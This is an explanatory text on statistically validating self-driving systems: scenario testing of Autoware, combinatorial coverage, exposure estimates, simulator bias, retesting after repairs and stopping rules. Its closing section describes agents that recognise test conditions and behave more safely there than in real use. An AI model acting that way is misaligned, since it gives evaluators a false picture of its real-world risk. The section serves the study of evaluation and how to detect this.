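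Testers can also repeat a scenario after changing the software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how simulation covers far more miles than test vehicles could drive with each new version. Simulation can reveal situations that the old version handled correctly but the new one does not.

Liu and colleagues mainly tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation on 14 skills such as responding to a car that cuts in. Each skill had 33 to 99 concrete scenarios. The system drove each scenario three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed six skills. On the other eight, its collision rate ranged from 2.6% of runs (left turns across traffic) to 79% (pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk). The scenarios were weighted towards dangerous ones, so these percentages are not failure probabilities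 for ordinary driving.

To estimate a crash rate, Liu and colleagues simulated continuous traffic on a copy of a test track, made dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles more common, and corrected for this with importance weights. Over about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A thousand miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have been enough to reveal a crash rate this high. Making dangerous manoeuvres more common helps most when a car is nearly as safe as a human driver, and this experiment did not test such a car.

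### Combinations multiply

Suppose a tester varies light, rain, traffic, speed and road layout at four levels each. This makes 4⁵, or 1,024, scenarios, so 1,000 episodes allow about one per scenario. If the tester picks the scenario for each episode at random, the test will miss about 385 of them.

Menzel and colleagues mention combinatorial methods for choosing a smaller set of scenarios. With five conditions at four levels each, 16 scenarios can include every pairing of levels from any two conditions. Such a set exposes any failure that a particular pair of levels always causes. But it may miss a failure that requires three particular levels, such as night, rain and a bend, because it includes only a quarter of the possible triples.

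Testers who divide a continuous condition into levels also assume that nothing unexpected happens between those levels. Liu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), which proposes a rule for how many scenarios are enough. They assume that a car that passes one concrete scenario will very probably pass others in a neighbourhood around it, and they make the neighbourhood smaller where the risk is higher. The tester adds scenarios until the calculated confidence reaches a target, such as 95%.

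That confidence is justified only if the assumption holds. In the example of a car cutting in, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure within a neighbourhood to zero. Autoware passed all 36 scenarios for this skill. If these had been a random sample and the tester had assumed nothing about neighbouring scenarios, 36 passes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%.

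A fault in Autoware shows how the assumption can fail. On a small roundabout, Autoware tried to steer around a car that had encroached slightly on its path, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a test with the cars placed slightly differently would have missed it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) also cites research showing that behaviour does not always vary smoothly between tested values.

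### What nobody thought to list

Liu and colleagues found the roundabout fault in the simulated traffic, not in the tests of listed skills. They found another when Autoware stopped in a junction on a green light. The module that predicts other vehicles' movements ignored traffic lights, so it predicted that a car from the side would drive through a red one. Both faults left the car blocking the road without hitting anything. The tests of listed skills counted every run without a collision as a success, so even with the right scenario they could have passed a stuck car.

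The calculated risk also leaves out any type of scenario that the tester has not thought of. Suppose a tester calculates a failure probability of 0.022% for the suburban car without considering roadworks with contradictory lane markings. If such roadworks make up 0.05% of the car's scenarios and the car fails in half of them, they add 0.025 percentage points, and the actual failure probability is 0.047%, more than double the tester's figure.

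Recorded driving can reveal types of scenario that nobody listed, but when many types are rare, a log is likely to miss some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 types that each occur once in 100,000 scenarios. A log of 100,000 random scenarios will miss about 370 of them, and together the missing types make up 0.37% of all driving. If the car failed in even a tenth of them, those failures would add more risk than the suburban car's entire calculated risk. Simulated traffic has a similar limitation. It can combine vehicles and pedestrians in new ways, but it cannot produce anything its designers left out.

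### How often does each situation occur?

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates exposure by counting how often a scenario type occurs in recorded driving. Software tags the recordings with activities such as braking or changing lanes, then searches for the combination of tags that defines the scenario type.

The rarest scenario types are often the most dangerous, and their frequencies are the least certain. If pedestrians step out in ten of 10,000 recorded scenarios, the estimated exposure is 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The contribution of these scenarios to the suburban car's risk is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost four, even if the failure probability of 3% is exact.

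In practice, both numbers are estimates. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, if each has an upper bound with 97.5% confidence, multiplying the bounds gives an upper bound on the product of the two numbers with at least 95% confidence. With 20 scenario types, a tester using this approach needs 40 bounds, each with 99.875% confidence, to keep 95% confidence overall. For a type with no failures in n tests, this raises the upper bound on the failure probability from about 3/n to about 6.7/n.

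Exposure can also change when a city builds new roads, and it depends on how the car itself drives. A car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will have more vehicles cutting in front of it, and one that brakes harder than people expect may be hit from behind more often. Exposures estimated from recordings of human drivers could therefore be wrong for a self-driving car on the same streets.

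### The simulator and the road

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether the failure rate in a simulator is similar to the rate on the road. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require at least a 95% probability that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The probability is 83%, so the simulator fails. An improved simulator gives 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes.

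The difference between the two estimates has three parts:

difference = sampling error in simulation + bias of the simulator + sampling error on the road

More simulated runs reduce only the sampling error in simulation. In the example, another 50,000 runs give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%, but this interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with any rate from about 2.1% to 5.4%, and simulation cannot narrow that range without separate evidence that the simulator is accurate.

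The comparison is least informative for the rare failures that matter most. If a car crashes in one scenario in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator in which the car could never crash would seem to match the road results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that similar failure rates can come from quite different failures.

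Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. This agreement is not independent evidence of realism, because they had adjusted the drivers' error rate so that crashes would match real statistics. The simulation also gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so it left out failures to see a pedestrian or another car. Such failures could make Autoware's real crash rate even higher.

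### After a repair

When a test reveals a fault, developers usually repair it, but the earlier results describe the agent before the repair. To keep using them, a tester would need evidence that the repair changed nothing else. This is especially hard to show for a neural network, because further training adjusts parameters that the network may use in many situations. Rerunning the old scenarios will show which ones the agent no longer passes. But if the developers trained the agent on those scenarios, passing them is weaker evidence that it can handle similar ones. KataGo's developers discovered this when they trained it on positions with rings of stones.

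Betschinske and colleagues describe a road test based on ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driving functions, in which a car must cover a set distance without a dangerous error. After an error, the developers may have to change the car and start a new test from zero. Extending the old test would give an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck.

Restarting the test after a failure also gives the car another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the test is long enough that a car just below the required standard passes only 5% of the time. If the developers make ten attempts and none of their repairs helps, the car has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Anyone judging the final result needs to know how many attempts came before it.

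Sequential tests let testers check the results as they arrive, so they do not have to restart after every error. However, these tests cannot practically reduce the minimum length of a test. Betschinske and colleagues calculated that a common version with a 1% chance of passing an unsafe car could be shorter than this minimum only if it had more than about a 92% chance of rejecting a car that is good enough.

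### When is a test long enough?

There is no agreed rule for when to stop testing. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes stopping once the scenarios meet a set of coverage requirements and the Wilson interval for every group of scenarios is narrow enough. For an interval two percentage points wide, each group needs 189 runs without a failure, or more than 193,000 runs for the 1,024 combinations above. The failure rate in each group could still be as high as 2%, which would make a car unusable if it applied to left turns.

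Coverage counts the scenarios the tester has tried, so it does not measure the residual risk, which depends on how the car will behave in all the others. Zhao and colleagues argue that the rule for when to stop testing should start from the risk people are willing to accept. Betschinske and colleagues looked for published thresholds for sufficient coverage and found none.

Two recent tools help with coverage but do not supply such a threshold. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automatically identifies the situations in a collection of driving data. Its network uses signals that the car's software has already computed from its sensors to predict which of 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, occur in a scene of 5 to 15 seconds. The network was trained on labels produced by a larger vision-language model, which had been trained on 8,000 labelled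 scenes.

On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. (The F1 score combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.) SCOUT took about 7 seconds per scene, and the larger model took 69. A largely automated system produced the reference labels, which Yildiz and colleagues treat as human, so the scores mostly measure agreement with another program. Even perfect labels would show only that a situation is in the data, not whether the car handled it well.

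Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, describes a method for focusing a limited test on risky conditions. Engineers define "slices", such as images taken at night or with a pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle, and give each a weight. The method then selects the images with the highest total weight. A language model can suggest slices that the engineers might overlook, which they then review.

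Hüger tried this on a standard object detector and 1,000 street images, from which each method selected 200. Of the images selected at random, 34.0% belonged to a slice and contained a pedestrian the detector had missed, compared with 98.5% of those selected by RISC.

Most of this increase comes from how the measure is defined. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and could not count, however many pedestrians the detector missed in them. About 37% of randomly selected images could count and 34.0% did, so choosing 200 eligible images at random would have scored about 93%. Several slices also depend on the detector's output. An image in which it missed every pedestrian could not enter the slice for small pedestrians, although a tester would want to find such an image.

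RISC's rule for reporting results, which requires the tester to state which slices had too little data, is more useful. Only two of the 1,000 images were dark and only three had glare, so the experiment shows almost nothing about either condition, as Hüger acknowledges.

### Scenarios or miles?

Zhao and colleagues also compared scenario testing with ordinary mileage as ways to make a car safer. They treat mileage as a series of scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile. In their model, a car has one fault, which causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q. If a test triggers the fault, the developers remove it completely without creating a new one. After t random scenarios, the expected failure probability is

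q(1 − q)ᵗ

because the fault remains only if every test misses it. With scenario testing, it is

q × Π (1 − dᵢ)^(tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the number of tests of type i and dᵢ is the chance that one of them triggers the fault. If the fault is equally likely to appear in every type, so that all the dᵢ equal d, scenario testing is better whenever d is greater than q.

The comparison is more complicated for a fault that affects only one scenario type. Suppose the tester divides the tests evenly among n types and, within each type, chooses scenarios that are as hard as those in ordinary driving. Scenario testing then does better if the affected type makes up less than 1/n of driving, and worse if it makes up more. (The paper's last sentence on this case has the result the wrong way round.) Here are two examples with 1,000 tests and ten types:

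| | Fault in a rare type | Fault in a common type |
|---|---|---|
| Type's share of driving | 0.2% | 80% |
| Failure probability within the type | 5% | 0.1% |
| Overall failure probability before testing | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Chance that 1,000 random scenarios find it | 10% | 55% |
| Chance that 100 tests of each type find it | 99% | 10% |
| Expected failure probability after random testing | 0.009% | 0.036% |
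| Expected failure probability after scenario testing | 0.00006% | 0.072% |

Scenario testing almost always finds the rare fault, but the common one initially caused eight times as many failures. Rare faults can also outnumber common ones. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

The result for the common fault is mainly an argument against dividing tests evenly. A tester who knew the exposures could give the common type 800 of the 1,000 tests and do as well as random testing. Testers also usually choose difficult scenarios within each type, which would further improve their chances if the fault appeared there. The model is a proof of concept, and it assumes perfect repairs, which is optimistic for a neural network.

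Dividing tests evenly among scenario types can also leave more uncertainty about the remaining risk. Suppose a car passes 300 tests of each of ten types, and one type makes up 95% of driving. That type could still have a failure probability of 1%, so the overall failure probability could be about 0.95%. If the car had instead passed 3,000 random scenarios, the upper bound on the overall failure probability would be 0.1%.

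Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the road mileage needed to estimate residual risk, including scenario testing, and concluded that none can fully replace that mileage. They rated each approach on four criteria, such as whether its effect can be calculated and whether important steps are missing, and describe the ratings as subjective. One approach they consider promising, extreme value analysis, uses the distribution of near misses to estimate the rate of collisions. It requires less driving because near misses are much more common than collisions, but the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst measures closeness to a collision.

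### Agents that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use. A capable agent may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as artificial-looking traffic or an unusually tidy task. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if training rewarded caution only in scenes that resembled tests. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 2% of all others. Adding more recognisable tests would make the estimate of the 0.1% rate more precise without revealing the 2% rate. Liu and colleagues randomised the traffic on every lap partly to make their test harder to game. This prevents a system from memorising a route, but the system may still recognise that it is in a simulation. Evaluators can look for the problem by adding and removing cues that suggest a test, and by comparing test results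 with records of actual use under the same conditions.
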